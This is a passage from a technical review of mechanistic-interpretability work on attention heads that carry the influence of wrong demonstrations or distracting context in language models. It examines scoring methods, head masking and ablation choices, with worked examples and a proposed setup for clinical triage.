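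*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) provides more specific support. It studies the base versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. Jiao and colleagues used later-trained versions of these two models, among others. The task was to sort sentences into two classes with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". According to the paper, middle-layer heads write the class of each sentence into the residual stream at the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, upper-layer heads compare the class of the new sentence with these records and copy the labels that match.

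Gao and Gao corrupted a demonstration by replacing its sentence with one from the other class and keeping the original label. With six demonstrations, this reduced the correct label's lead over the other label by 2.87 logits. The changed keys at the label positions in the upper layers accounted for 2.35 logits of that loss. The model had in effect stored the label under the wrong class, and later heads retrieved it from there. This supports a division between writing and reading, though the task was simpler than inferring an operation.

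About twenty heads wrote the class into the labels, and none accounted for more than 5% of the effect. Disabling six of them had no more effect than disabling six random heads from the same layers. If a wrong arithmetic rule is carried in the same way, intervening on a few heads will block only part of it.

### Scoring vulnerability heads

To find the heads behind the first phase, Jiao and colleagues measured how much each head attends to a demonstration and how much its output changes when that demonstration is wrong. They took both measurements at a single token *F*, just before the place where the answer should begin. The first quantity is the attention allocation of a head to demonstration *p*:

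$$A^{(p)}=\frac{1}{|D_p|}\sum_{t\in D_p}a_{F,t}$$

*D<sub>p</sub>* is the set of tokens in that demonstration and *a<sub>F,t</sub>* is the attention weight from *F* to token *t*. The second is the head's sensitivity, the change in its output *o* relative to the size of its clean output:

$$S^{(p)}=\frac{\lVert o_{\text{corrupt}}-o_{\text{clean}}\rVert_2}{\lVert o_{\text{clean}}\rVert_2+\epsilon}$$

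The small constant *ε* prevents division by zero. Jiao and colleagues averaged the result over the possible wrong rules. The vulnerability score is *A* × *S*.

Suppose the subtraction line has ten tokens and a head puts 0.4 of its attention on them, so that *A* = 0.04. If its output is (3, 4) on the clean prompt and (3, 1) on the corrupted one, the clean output has length 5 and the change has length 3. The sensitivity is 3/5 = 0.6, and the vulnerability score is 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024. A head with twice that sensitivity but only 0.05 of its attention on the line would score 0.006.

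*A* and *S* were only weakly correlated across heads, so their product combines two largely separate properties. Most heads scored near zero. Jiao and colleagues describe the high-scoring heads as belonging to early and middle layers, but in Qwen3-4B these heads are mostly before layer 30 of 36, a range that extends well past the middle of the model.

The formula doesn't measure how unevenly a head attends to the demonstrations, although Jiao and colleagues introduced it to explain why some positions do more damage than others. For example, a head that spreads 0.8 of its attention evenly over four ten-token demonstrations has *A* = 0.02 for each. A head that puts 0.15 on one demonstration and the rest on the start of the prompt has *A* = 0.015 for that demonstration. If both heads are equally sensitive, the one with even attention scores higher. Comparing each demonstration's share with the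 average over all demonstrations would correct this.

Sensitivity also doesn't measure the direction in which a head's output moves. A head whose output moved towards addition when the subtraction line appeared would count as sensitive too, and silencing it would do harm.

Measuring only at *F* can also miss heads that act earlier in the prompt. Gao and Gao found heads that write into the labels at the demonstrations, and Ye and colleagues describe heads, also acting at the demonstrations, that respond to a surprising sum at the position of its answer. Such heads can carry the wrong rule into the residual stream and still score close to zero.

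### Scoring susceptible heads

For the second phase, Jiao and colleagues used direct logit attribution, which estimates how far one head's output alone raises or lowers a token's logit. The estimate works because the final residual stream is a sum of the outputs of all the components. They define the susceptibility score in words, as the fall in a head's preference for the correct rule over the corrupted one when one demonstration is wrong. Using the form of attribution that Gao and Gao give, the score is

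$$d_h=\frac{(u_{\text{right}}-u_{\text{wrong}})\cdot(\gamma\odot o_h)}{\rho},\qquad \text{Susceptibility}_h=d_h^{\text{clean}}-d_h^{\text{corrupt}}$$

The vectors *u* are the rows of the unembedding matrix for the names of the two operations, such as "plus" and "minus". The final normalisation divides the residual stream by its size *ρ* and multiplies each entry by a learned factor in *γ*.

Suppose that on the clean prompt a head adds 0.5 to the logit of "plus" and subtracts 0.1 from the logit of "minus", so its preference for the correct rule is 0.6. On the corrupted prompt it adds 0.3 to "plus" and 0.4 to "minus", so its preference is −0.1. Its susceptibility is the drop in preference, 0.7. Another head whose preference falls from 1.2 to 0.5 has the same susceptibility.

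Masking these two heads would have opposite direct effects. On the corrupted prompt, the first head supports the wrong rule by 0.1, so masking it helps slightly. The second still supports the right rule by 0.5, so masking it does harm. The score measures how much a head's contribution changes, but masking removes the whole contribution. An engineer who plans to mask heads should therefore also check the sign of *d<sub>h</sub>* on corrupted prompts.

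The susceptible heads were concentrated in the late layers. This fits the hypothesis, but attribution would tend to produce the same pattern anyway, because it assigns an effect to whichever component writes to the logits last. Gao and Gao found this bias in Qwen3-4B. When they reversed the right answer by changing the classes in the demonstrations, attribution assigned about a quarter of the change to the heads in layers 21 to 29 and most of it to those in layers 30 to 35. But when they intervened on twenty heads that read the labels, they found that about 60% of the effect passed through those heads. Attribution had assigned much of this effect to the later components that relayed it.

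### Why not patch the heads instead?

Activation patching is the usual alternative to attribution. A researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, replaces one component's output with its output from the clean prompt, and measures how far the answer recovers:

$$\text{Recovery}=\frac{P_{\text{patched}}-P_{\text{corrupt}}}{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

*P* is the probability of the correct answer. If it is 0.2 on the corrupted prompt, 0.8 on the clean one and 0.5 after patching, recovery is 50%.

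Jiao and colleagues rejected patching because it can't separate their two phases. Replacing an early head's output with its clean version removes the wrong evidence before it reaches the late heads, so they have no conflict to resolve. The early head would then look important for resolving conflicts, although it only introduced one. Attribution leaves each head's input unchanged and measures what the head writes.

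The objection holds for ordinary patching, but path patching, which Ye and colleagues used, largely avoids it. In path patching, a replaced output reaches only the later components that the researcher chooses. Sending a late head's replaced output straight to the logits would measure that head's own effect, and would still be an experiment on the model, whereas attribution is a calculation.

Attribution can also identify an important head whose removal does not correct the errors. In Pythia-1B, Liu found the heads that most strongly promoted a wrong label and set their outputs to zero. The errors remained, and accuracy with balanced labels fell. Patching clean outputs into four heads, however, restored 87.6% of the lost probability. Both methods ranked the same head first, so poor head selection does not fully explain why zeroing failed. These heads promote labels in general, and zeroing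 them removes support for correct labels as well as wrong ones.

Liu's demonstrations all carried the same label, so this isn't a direct test of one wrong example among several. It does show why high recovery from patching is weak evidence of how well masking would work. Patching supplies the right information from a clean copy of the prompt, which an operator with unreliable demonstrations doesn't have. Patching may also favour particular kinds of head. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced random words in ordinary text given to GPT-2. They found that recovery was highest for heads that tend to copy tokens, though they don't claim that the copying caused it.

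### What masking achieved

Jiao and colleagues tested their scores by masking the highest-scoring heads and measuring accuracy on corrupted Operator Induction prompts. The table gives the relative change in accuracy, in per cent, with their reported uncertainty.

| Model | Heads masked | 5 heads | 8 heads | 10 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Vulnerability | 1.58 ± 1.57 | 4.91 ± 1.55 | 8.49 ± 1.58 |
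| | Susceptible | 10.33 ± 1.48 | 8.41 ± 1.18 | 8.21 ± 1.50 |
| | Random | −0.85 ± 0.42 | −2.34 ± 0.38 | −4.67 ± 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | Vulnerability | 1.94 ± 0.87 | 0.88 ± 0.66 | 1.58 ± 0.90 |
| | Susceptible | 1.58 ± 0.90 | 1.94 ± 0.87 | 1.94 ± 0.87 |
| | Random | −0.44 ± 0.20 | −2.07 ± 0.85 | −4.24 ± 1.03 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Vulnerability | −0.03 ± 1.47 | 11.12 ± 1.34 | 8.21 ± 1.38 |
| | Susceptible | 0.93 ± 1.46 | 4.34 ± 1.42 | 1.33 ± 1.50 |
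| | Random | −0.67 ± 0.39 | −2.15 ± 0.52 | −4.38 ± 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Vulnerability | 3.89 ± 1.39 | 4.63 ± 1.39 | 1.97 ± 1.44 |
| | Susceptible | 1.30 ± 1.43 | 2.00 ± 1.41 | 1.38 ± 1.49 |
| | Random | −0.93 ± 0.41 | −2.56 ± 0.36 | −4.92 ± 0.53 |

Only two of the 24 results for selected heads reach the headline improvement of more than 10%. The 24 results average 3.9%, and five are smaller than their reported uncertainty. These percentages are relative, so if a model answers 60% of corrupted prompts correctly, the best result, 11.12%, raises its accuracy by 6.7 percentage points, and the average result raises it by 2.3. The average gain is small compared with the mean loss of 16 points from one wrong demonstration.

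The gains vary greatly between models. Qwen3-4B's gains all stay below 2%, and five of its six results take one of two values, probably because masking changed only a few answers. Llama-3.2-3B gains nothing with five vulnerability heads masked, 11.12% with eight, and 8.21% with ten, so testing only five would have made the method look ineffective on this model. The jump between five and eight could mean that one of the three added heads matters most, or that the heads compensate for one another until enough of them are masked.

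The comparison with random heads is the strongest evidence that the scores identify a real difference between heads. Masking random heads lowered accuracy in every case, by 0.4% to 4.9%, whereas masking the selected heads almost always raised it. The comparison would be stricter if the random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones, as they did in Gao and Gao's experiments, because removing heads at different depths may do different amounts of harm. Compared with the unmasked model, which is the baseline that matters to an operator, most of the gains are modest.

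Jiao and colleagues do not report accuracy on clean prompts after masking, so we can't tell whether the masked heads carry the wrong rule or whether removing them improves the model's answers in general. Gao and Gao found that the second explanation is plausible. About two dozen heads in Qwen3-4B suppress whichever label appeared most recently, and disabling them nearly tripled the correct label's average lead on prompts without errors. Disabling them also biased the model towards the last label in the prompt, which the higher average does not reveal.

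The missing figure also matters in practice, because an operator who can't tell which prompts contain errors has to mask the heads on all of them. If one prompt in ten contains an error and masking adds 6.7 points on those prompts, an average loss of 0.75 points on the other nine would cancel the gain.

Jiao and colleagues also chose the heads under different conditions from those of the accuracy tests. They scored each head at one token, before any reasoning, and based susceptibility on the names of the operations. In the accuracy tests, the models reasoned at length and had to produce a number. A head that favours "minus" at the end of the prompt may be doing arithmetic, or nothing important, several hundred tokens later. A model may also return to 7 ? 2 = 5 in the middle of its reasoning through heads that neither score detected. Repeating the scoring at several points in the written reasoning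 would show whether the same heads stay important.

### Effects on position and on later heads

Masking vulnerability heads also made the accuracy drops more even across positions, reducing their variance by 12% to 22.5%, depending on the model and the number of heads. Variance is based on squared distances from the mean, so the typical distance fell by only 6% to 12%. In the earlier example with drops of 2, 3, 5 and 54 points, shrinking every distance from the mean by 12% would still leave a drop of about 49 points at the worst position.

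Masking heads can make the damage more even without reducing it much. The largest reduction in variance, 22.5%, came from masking eight heads in Qwen3-4B, which raised accuracy by only 0.88%. In Llama-3.2-3B, masking five heads reduced the variance by 13.5% and did not change accuracy. Jiao and colleagues give no variance figures for random heads, so masking any heads may produce some of the reduction.

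They also tested whether the two groups of heads are connected. In Qwen3-4B, masking the top vulnerability heads lowered the susceptibility scores of the leading late heads, such as head 29 in layer 30 and head 5 in layer 31, significantly more than masking random heads did, as the two-phase hypothesis predicts. But vulnerability heads process correct demonstrations as well as wrong ones, so masking them could also remove evidence for the right rule before it reaches the late heads. That would also lower the susceptibility scores, because a head that receives less information from the demonstrations has less to change.

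Gao and Gao tested such a connection more directly by changing the outputs of twenty label-reading heads and then preventing later heads from receiving the change. In Qwen3-4B, blocking this relay removed between a quarter and a third of the change's effect on the answer, so later heads carry part of it. In Llama-3.2-3B, blocking it removed none of the effect, so the label-reading heads affected the answer without the relay. Blocking late heads may therefore reduce a wrong example's influence in one model but not in another.

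## Choosing the data on which heads are selected

A head mask chosen on arithmetic puzzles helps with hospital triage only if the same heads matter in both tasks. Even within one task, a mask can work better on the prompts used to choose it than on new ones, because some of a model's thousand or so heads will score well on any small set of prompts by luck. Jiao and colleagues do not describe using separate questions to choose heads and to test them, so luck may account for part of their gains.

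They also scored each head separately, which gives little information about how heads act together. The alternative is to train a mask, using an optimiser to search for a set of heads that helps when removed together. Most of the evidence on whether removing such sets also helps on new prompts comes from research on contextual entrainment, a language model's tendency to raise the probability of any token that has already appeared in its prompt.

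*Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports this tendency in five models with up to 13 billion parameters. When a single random word was put in front of a question, Llama-3.1-8B's average probability of giving that word as the answer rose from 0.03% to 0.35%. Whole statements also raised the probability of the words in them, and false statements did so more than true ones. A true statement of the same kind as the question could also help the model answer correctly. Its top completions of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football", but after a sentence about Russian in Russia they changed to words for Spanish.

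### Training a mask

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, used prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". The first sentence is true but irrelevant, and it makes "Tokyo" compete with "Beijing". To find the heads responsible, they gave each head *i* an on/off gate controlled by a trainable number *α<sub>i</sub>*:

$$\tilde m_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\alpha_i+g_i}{\tau}\right),\qquad m_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \tilde m_i>\tfrac12\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

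When *m<sub>i</sub>* is 1, the gate sets the head's output to zero. As in the linear probes, *σ* gives a number between 0 and 1. The term *g<sub>i</sub>* is random noise, drawn again at every step. When *α<sub>i</sub>* is 2, the gate zeroes the head's output in about 88% of steps, and when *α<sub>i</sub>* is 0, it does so in half of them. The noise makes the search try many combinations of heads.

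An on/off gate gives an optimiser no useful gradient, because a small change in *α<sub>i</sub>* usually has no effect. The Gumbel-Sigmoid method solves this by running the model with the hard value *m<sub>i</sub>* while calculating the adjustment to *α<sub>i</sub>* as if the gate had the smooth value *m̃<sub>i</sub>*. During the search, the model's own weights stay fixed and the temperature *τ* falls, which pushes the smooth values towards 0 or 1.

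The optimiser needs a quantity to minimise. Let *M*(*x*) be the correct answer's lead on prompt *x*, which is the logit of "Beijing" minus the logit of "Tokyo". The loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\,\mathbb E_x\big[M_{\text{masked}}(x)-M(x)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{|H|}\sum_{i}\sigma(\alpha_i)$$

The first term falls as the mask increases the correct answer's average lead. The second term, meant to keep the set small, is a constant *λ* times the expected share of the |*H*| heads that the mask silences. Zheng and Shi set *λ* to 0.025, so silencing all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B would add only 0.025 to the loss, a penalty too weak to limit the set much. They controlled its size by ranking the heads by trained score and masking the top 80, the largest of the four sizes they tried.

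This loss has no term for prompts without a distraction, so the search can pick heads that the model needs on those prompts. It also keeps falling as the correct answer's lead grows, even when that lead is already large. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) addresses both problems. Its first loss term flattens out once the model prefers its natural answer to the sentence in the prompt, and an added term penalises changes that the mask makes to the model's predictions when there is no context.

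### Do different tasks need different heads?

Niu and colleagues trained a separate mask for each of 15 kinds of fact. The search selected 36 heads for capital cities and between 30 and 110 for the other kinds, or roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. The sets differed in size and membership, so Niu and colleagues concluded that these entrainment heads are largely specific to the task. If so, an operator would need a new mask for every kind of record.

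Their repeat runs weaken this conclusion. They ran the search for capitals five more times, and each run selected between 60 and 96 heads. Any two of these runs shared only 32% to 55% of the heads that either one selected. A difference between the lists for capitals and currencies may therefore come partly from variation between runs.

A better test is to apply a mask to a task it wasn't chosen for. On questions about a country's largest city, the mask for capitals raised the correct answer's lead by 4.59 logits, nearly as much as the 4.67 from that task's own mask. On questions about which company made a product, it raised the lead by only 3.80 logits, compared with 12.85 from that task's own mask, although that mask was also three times the size of the capitals mask. How well a mask transfers seems to depend on how similar the tasks are.

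Zheng and Shi tested this more systematically on 19 relations, including capitals, colours, parts of objects and kinds of animal. They measured margin recovery, the share of the correct answer's lost lead that a mask restores. The formula is the same as for activation patching, but it uses the correct answer's lead instead of its probability.

If "Beijing" leads "Tokyo" by 5 logits on the clean prompt and by 3 after the sentence about Japan, a mask that raises the lead to 4 has a recovery of 0.5. The table gives average recovery for heads chosen in four ways.

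| How the heads were chosen | 20 heads | 40 heads | 80 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search on a mixture of all 19 relations | 0.207 | 0.724 | 1.464 |
| A search on the tested relation only | 0.301 | 0.654 | 1.404 |
| Heads selected most often in the 19 separate searches | 0.364 | 0.639 | 1.350 |
| Heads rarely selected in those searches | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.082 |

With 80 heads, the mixed search did slightly better than searches on the tested relation, though relation-specific masks did better on two of the four families of relations. The more useful finding is that one mask did about as well as 19 separate ones.

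Zheng and Shi attribute this to a shared core of heads, noting that 75 of the 80 heads from the mixed search also appear in at least one relation-specific set. But about 63 of the 80 would appear even if each of the 19 relation-specific searches had picked 80 heads at random. The average overlap between the mixed set and a single relation-specific set is stronger evidence: 33 heads, compared with about 6 expected by chance. The low recovery from rarely selected heads also supports their explanation.

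Twenty heads from the mixed search recovered only 0.207, so a shared mask may have to be fairly large. For a small mask, choosing the heads that recur most often across separate searches worked better than using the scores from one mixed search, possibly because chance affects each search differently while the important heads recur.

These results don't show how the mixed mask would perform on an unfamiliar task, because all 19 relations contributed to its training data. The results for relation-specific masks are a better guide. Those masks recovered 1.404 on their own relation, 0.956 on others in the same family and 0.838 on relations from different families, which is about 60% of the effect on their own relation.

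Recovery also fell when the test prompts used a different template from the one used for selection, for example "is classified as" in place of "is a kind of". It fell from 1.721 to 0.968 for taxonomy relations and by 11% to 14% for the other three families. Zheng and Shi repeated their main analyses on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with similar results, but neither model is larger than Llama-3.1-8B.

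### Why recovery above 1 is no bonus

A recovery of 1 means that the mask restores the correct answer's lead to its size on the clean prompt, which has no distraction. At 1.464, the lead is larger than that, so the mask must have done more than undo the distraction.

Niu and colleagues' results for capitals show where the excess can come from. The correct capital led the distracting one by 10.76 logits without context and by 7.69 with it. Masking raised the lead to 13.20, a recovery of 1.79 times the loss. Most of the increase came from the distracting capital, whose logit dropped from 12.99 to 8.01, below the 8.75 it had without context. Some of the excess was harmless, because the context also raised the correct capital's logit by showing the model what kind of answer to give.

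But the larger lead barely changed the answers. The correct capital had an average rank of 1.00 with or without the distraction or the mask, so there were practically no wrong answers to correct. Margin recovery can look excellent while accuracy stays the same, so operators should judge a mask by accuracy.

Zheng and Shi also patched clean outputs into the 80 heads at the answer position instead of silencing them. This recovered about 60% of the lost lead, much less than silencing did. The gap may be partly because silencing acts on the whole prompt. But silencing also removes output that the distraction never changed, and that output could be useful on other prompts.

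Over-recovery is a particular concern with demonstrations. In all three studies, the competing answer in the context was always wrong, so a search could succeed by finding heads whose removal suppresses whatever the prompt mentions. In triage, the right urgency level will often appear among the retrieved cases. A mask that pushes repeated answers below their normal probability could then make the correct answer less likely.

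### Damage from narrow selection

Selecting heads on one relation also did more harm to ordinary answers. Zheng and Shi asked Llama-3.1-8B factual questions without distractions and counted how often the correct answer was among its three most probable tokens. The unmasked model scored 82.9%. It scored 84.1% with the shared mask, 78.5% on average with relation-specific masks, and 72.2% with the mask selected on capitals. The capitals mask lowered the score on questions about which constellation a star is in from 85.6% to 41.7%.

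Niu and colleagues, by contrast, found that their own mask for capitals did little damage. It lowered average accuracy on ten subjects of a general knowledge exam from 56.3% to 55.5%. The difference may be because their mask turned off only 36 heads, while Zheng and Shi's turned off 80.

Liu and Chu provide independent support for shared masks. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They defined shared heads as those selected in at least 8 of 16 relation-specific searches, and these heads made up 2% to 4% of each model's total. They measured entrainment as the increase in a sentence's average log-probability per token once the sentence had appeared in the prompt.

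| Mask | Entrainment | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with distracting context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Relation-specific | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |
| Shared | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |

The relation-specific masks almost eliminated entrainment, while the shared masks only halved it. But the shared masks gave more correct answers both with and without context, so the heads whose masking most reduces a symptom are not always the best ones to mask. Even the shared masks restored less than a quarter of the accuracy lost by adding the context, so a user who knew the context was irrelevant would have done better to delete it.

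Damage to learning from demonstrations matters most here. Zheng and Shi's shared mask did not impair simple spelling and translation from examples. On harder tasks, where the model had to learn an artificial mapping from the prompt, the correct answer was among the ten most probable tokens 61.0% of the time, down from 66.9%, although the top answer was right as often as before. The loss was largest on tasks with invented labels, which resemble the "zandolex" task, where the model has only the prompt to learn from.

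### Transfer between tasks with conflicting demonstrations

Jiao and colleagues provide the only direct evidence on whether heads transfer between tasks when demonstrations conflict. In Qwen3-4B, Operator Induction and Fake Word Inference shared 10 of their top 20 susceptible heads, which reduce their support for the correct rule, but only 4 of their top 20 vulnerability heads, which attend to the wrong demonstration and react to it. Both overlaps exceed chance, since two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average.

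The difference is plausible because prompt layout affects where a head attends, and the two tasks have different layouts. Late heads that favour one candidate answer over another may function similarly in both. If so, susceptible heads are the better starting point for a mask meant to cover several tasks, though the evidence comes from only one model and two artificial tasks.

Jiao and colleagues then masked the top 10 susceptible heads from Fake Word Inference while the models solved corrupted Operator Induction prompts. Accuracy rose by 3.80% in relative terms, averaged across models. Masking the 10 susceptible heads found on Operator Induction itself had raised it by an average of 3.2%. The difference is small enough to be noise, but the heads from Fake Word Inference did no worse.

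This is encouraging for transfer, but the relative gain of 3.80% is modest, and without accuracy figures for clean prompts it still doesn't show that the heads deal with conflicts in particular. Jiao and colleagues didn't report the reverse test, from arithmetic to invented words, or a cross-task test of vulnerability heads.

Intrusion heads, which read irrelevant text while their support for the correct answer weakens, transferred more consistently. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used simple factual questions to select ten of these heads in each of four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. When they repeated the selection on five other tasks, they got at least nine of the same ten heads each time. The selected heads differed more between versions of the same model. When they excluded heads that also retrieve useful information, the base and instruction-tuned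 versions of Llama-3.1-8B shared only six of ten heads.

### How far these tasks are from real records

Kukreja and colleagues repeated the selection on other tasks, one of which used biomedical research abstracts, the closest material to real documents in these studies. However, the abstracts they added were irrelevant to the question, whereas a mislabelled patient record is relevant but wrong. Zheng and Shi's prompts are two short sentences built from templates, with single-token answers. The operator and invented-word tasks use demonstrations of a few words, each with one clear answer. A triage note, by contrast, can run to several paragraphs, mention several conditions and support more than one urgency level.

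Zheng and Shi also measured recovery only on prompts where the model favoured the correct answer without the distraction and where the distraction cut that answer's lead by at least half a logit. This filter kept 1,722 of the 2,280 test prompts, but fewer than half of the prompts about attributes such as colour and size. It makes sense for studying the mechanism, but an operator can't apply it without knowing the right answer. The average benefit over all incoming prompts is therefore likely to be smaller than the recovery they report.

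### Building a selection set

The search needs prompts with known correct answers, even if the deployed system will use records that nobody has checked. A hospital would have to take past cases whose urgency levels experienced clinicians have reviewed and deliberately corrupt some of the labels. The false labels should resemble real mistakes. In the Californian visits that Sax and colleagues studied, the assigned level was too urgent almost nine times as often as it was not urgent enough, so replacing labels at random would produce the wrong mixture of errors.

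The set should vary the features that a mask might otherwise depend on, including the type of complaint, the wording of the notes, the number of retrieved cases and the position of the false label. It should also include prompts with no false label and prompts in which the correct answer appears among the demonstrations. Some prompts should contain a correct dissenting case, because otherwise the search may favour heads whose removal makes the model follow the majority. For the loss, Liu and Chu's version is a better starting point than one that only increases the correct answer's lead.

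An operator should run the search on the exact model to be deployed, repeat it on different parts of the data, and select the heads that recur across runs. The operator should then choose how many heads to mask by measuring accuracy on prompts set aside for that purpose, because results for 5 or 10 heads may not predict those for 40 or 80.

The final test should use whole categories that were excluded from head selection. If the heads were selected on cases of chest pain, injury and fever, the test could use cases of abdominal pain, with notes from a different clinic. New cases of chest pain would only show whether the mask works on complaints it was chosen for.

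## Choosing how to intervene on a head

Once an engineer has a list of heads, they can intervene in several ways. The simplest interventions only edit the stored weights. Limiting what a head attends to requires knowing where the suspect text is in the prompt, and restoring a head's normal output requires running the model a second time on a clean prompt.

### Setting the output to zero

The heads in a layer share one output matrix, in which each head has its own block of rows. If *z<sub>h</sub>* is the weighted sum of value vectors for head *h*, the heads together add this to the residual stream:

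$$\sum_h z_h\,W_o^{(h)}$$

Setting the block W<sub>o</sub><sup>(h)</sup> to zero removes head *h* from the sum on every prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, each head's vector has 128 entries, so removing head 5, counting from zero, means zeroing rows 640 to 767. (Many libraries store the matrix transposed, so these rows become columns.) The edited model takes no more compute to run than the original, and restoring the saved block undoes the change. Zeroing part of the value matrix instead would be a mistake in this model, because its heads share keys and values in groups of four.

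A zero removes more than the information about a wrong example. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) separates a head's output into its average over a set of reference prompts and a part that varies with the prompt:

$$o_h(x)=\mu_h+\delta_h(x)$$

The effect of a corrupted demonstration is in *δ<sub>h</sub>*, but zeroing the head also removes the average, *μ<sub>h</sub>*. Later layers were trained with that average present, so removing it can put the model in a state that rarely or never occurred in training, even if the head does nothing useful for the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) shows this effect in models cut down to the components needed for one task. The reduced models had to keep more components to perform well when the discarded ones were replaced with zeros than when they were replaced with averages.

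### Writing a constant instead

Replacing a head's output with its average removes only *δ<sub>h</sub>*. This takes little more work than zeroing, since the engineer zeroes the same block and adds *μ<sub>h</sub>* to the layer's output as a constant. What the average keeps depends on the reference prompts. An average over triage prompts keeps whatever the head contributes to every triage answer, such as support for the names of the urgency levels, while an average over unrelated text loses it. An average may also be unlike anything the head writes on a real prompt. For example, if a head writes one vector for addition and the opposite vector for subtraction, its average is close to zero.

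Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes information that the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that later layers treat the prompt as a different one or receive signals that contradict each other. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they search for the constant that changes the model's predictions least:

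$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb E_x\,\mathcal L\big(M(x;\,o_h=a),\,M(x)\big)$$

*M*(*x*) is the intact model's prediction, and 𝓛 measures how far the edited model's prediction is from it. No replacement that ignores the prompt can have a lower average loss than the best constant, because the average loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from constant ones. Li and Janson search for the best constant by gradient descent, starting from the head's mean output.

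One test used GPT-2 small and sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant caused 11.1% of the loss that zeroing caused and 33.0% of the loss that using the average caused. Most of the harm from zeroing a typical component therefore came from the zero itself, not the missing information.

The form of replacement seems to matter less for heads that a task depends on heavily. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school mathematics problems lowered performance by 40.6%, and replacing them with averages lowered it by 36.3%. The standard deviations were about 6 points, so the two effects may not differ. Zeroing five random heads lowered performance by 6.0%. Most of the loss from replacing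 the important heads came from removing information that a better constant could not have supplied.

The best constant keeps the model close to its original predictions, including the wrong ones it makes when demonstrations are unreliable, so the engineer should compute the constant on clean prompts only.

### Rescaling

Multiplying a head's block of the output matrix by a number *α* rescales the head's output. An *α* of 0.5 halves the output, 0 removes it, and values above 1 amplify it. This also adds no computation at run time. Values between 0 and 1 disturb later layers less than zeroing does, but they leave part of the wrong signal in place.

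A fixed scale multiplies a head's output by the same factor on every prompt, even if the head helps on some prompts and does harm on others. For example, the susceptible head's preference for the right rule was 0.6 on the clean prompt and −0.1 on the corrupted one. Halving its output raises that preference by 0.05 on the corrupted prompt but lowers it by 0.3 on the clean one. Reversing its output with *α* = −1 raises the preference by 0.2 on the corrupted prompt but lowers it by 1.2 on the clean one. Rescaling is most useful for a head that does harm on most prompts, or for strengthening one that reliably supports the right answer.

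### Limiting what a head reads

Targeted attention masking stops a head from reading chosen positions without removing the head. The engineer sets the head's scores for those positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their attention weights zero and redistributes their share among the remaining positions. Fast attention software often applies the same mask to every head in a layer, so masking only some heads may require slower or custom code. The system must also record where the suspect text starts and ends, and reapply the mask for each token it generates.

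Kukreja and colleagues developed this method for irrelevant text. Their running example is the prompt "The capital of Germany is". Adding "Computers are useful." in front lowered the logit for "Berlin" by 1.1, although the sentence names no other city. A true sentence about the capital of France raised it by 1.8, as one would expect from a helpful demonstration. A false statement that the capital of Germany is Munich lowered it by 2.6.

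To find the heads involved, they ran each question with and without irrelevant text and calculated an intrusion score:

$$s(h)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_h^{(i)}\,\max\!\big(0,\;d_h^{(i),\text{alone}}-d_h^{(i),\text{irrelevant}}\big)$$

*a<sub>h</sub>* is the total attention from the last position to the irrelevant text, and *d<sub>h</sub>* is the head's direct contribution to the correct answer's logit. If 0.4 of a head's attention goes to the sentence about computers and its contribution to the logit for "Berlin" falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the head scores 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 on that question. A head whose contribution rises scores zero. The score combines the attention term of the vulnerability score with the drop in contribution that the susceptibility score measures.

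Kukreja and colleagues then split each head's output into *P<sub>h</sub>*, which comes from the irrelevant text, and *U<sub>h</sub>*, which comes from everything else:

$$o_h=P_h+U_h$$

*P<sub>h</sub>* promoted words from the irrelevant text but had almost no direct effect on the logit for "Berlin". Support for "Berlin" fell because *U<sub>h</sub>* contributed less when the irrelevant text was present. One likely reason is that the irrelevant text competed for attention. In Qwen2.5-7B, the heads' attention to the irrelevant text rose by 0.23, and their attention to the words stating the relation, such as "capital of", fell by 0.09. Zeroing these heads would remove the support for "Berlin" that remains in *U<sub>h</sub>*.

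Masking removes *P<sub>h</sub>* and strengthens *U<sub>h</sub>*. If the inputs to the head stay the same, the masked head writes

$$\tilde o_h=\frac{U_h}{1-a_h}$$

Suppose a head gives 0.4 of its attention to the irrelevant sentence, 0.3 to "Germany", 0.2 to "capital" and 0.1 to the start of the prompt. Blocking the sentence multiplies the other weights by 1/0.6, or about 1.67, so they become 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17.

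Either part of this change can help. In GPT-2 XL with a long irrelevant passage, removing *P<sub>h</sub>* alone raised the correct answer's average log-probability by 0.156, strengthening *U<sub>h</sub>* alone raised it by 0.139, and doing both raised it by 0.277. In the four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, the full change had much smaller effects on simple facts, between −0.022 and +0.064.

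Multiplying the whole output by the same factor, without removing *P<sub>h</sub>*, was far riskier. In Pythia-6.9B with the long passage, it lowered the correct answer's average log-probability by 5.1, equivalent to dividing its probability by about 160. A masked head still writes a weighted average of value vectors, as it normally does. Scaling up an unmasked head's output makes the weights add up to more than one, and to much more if most of its attention was on the irrelevant text. Masking is therefore less likely to push the model into unfamiliar states, although masking 95% of a head's attention multiplies the remaining weights by 20.

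### How much accuracy the mask restored

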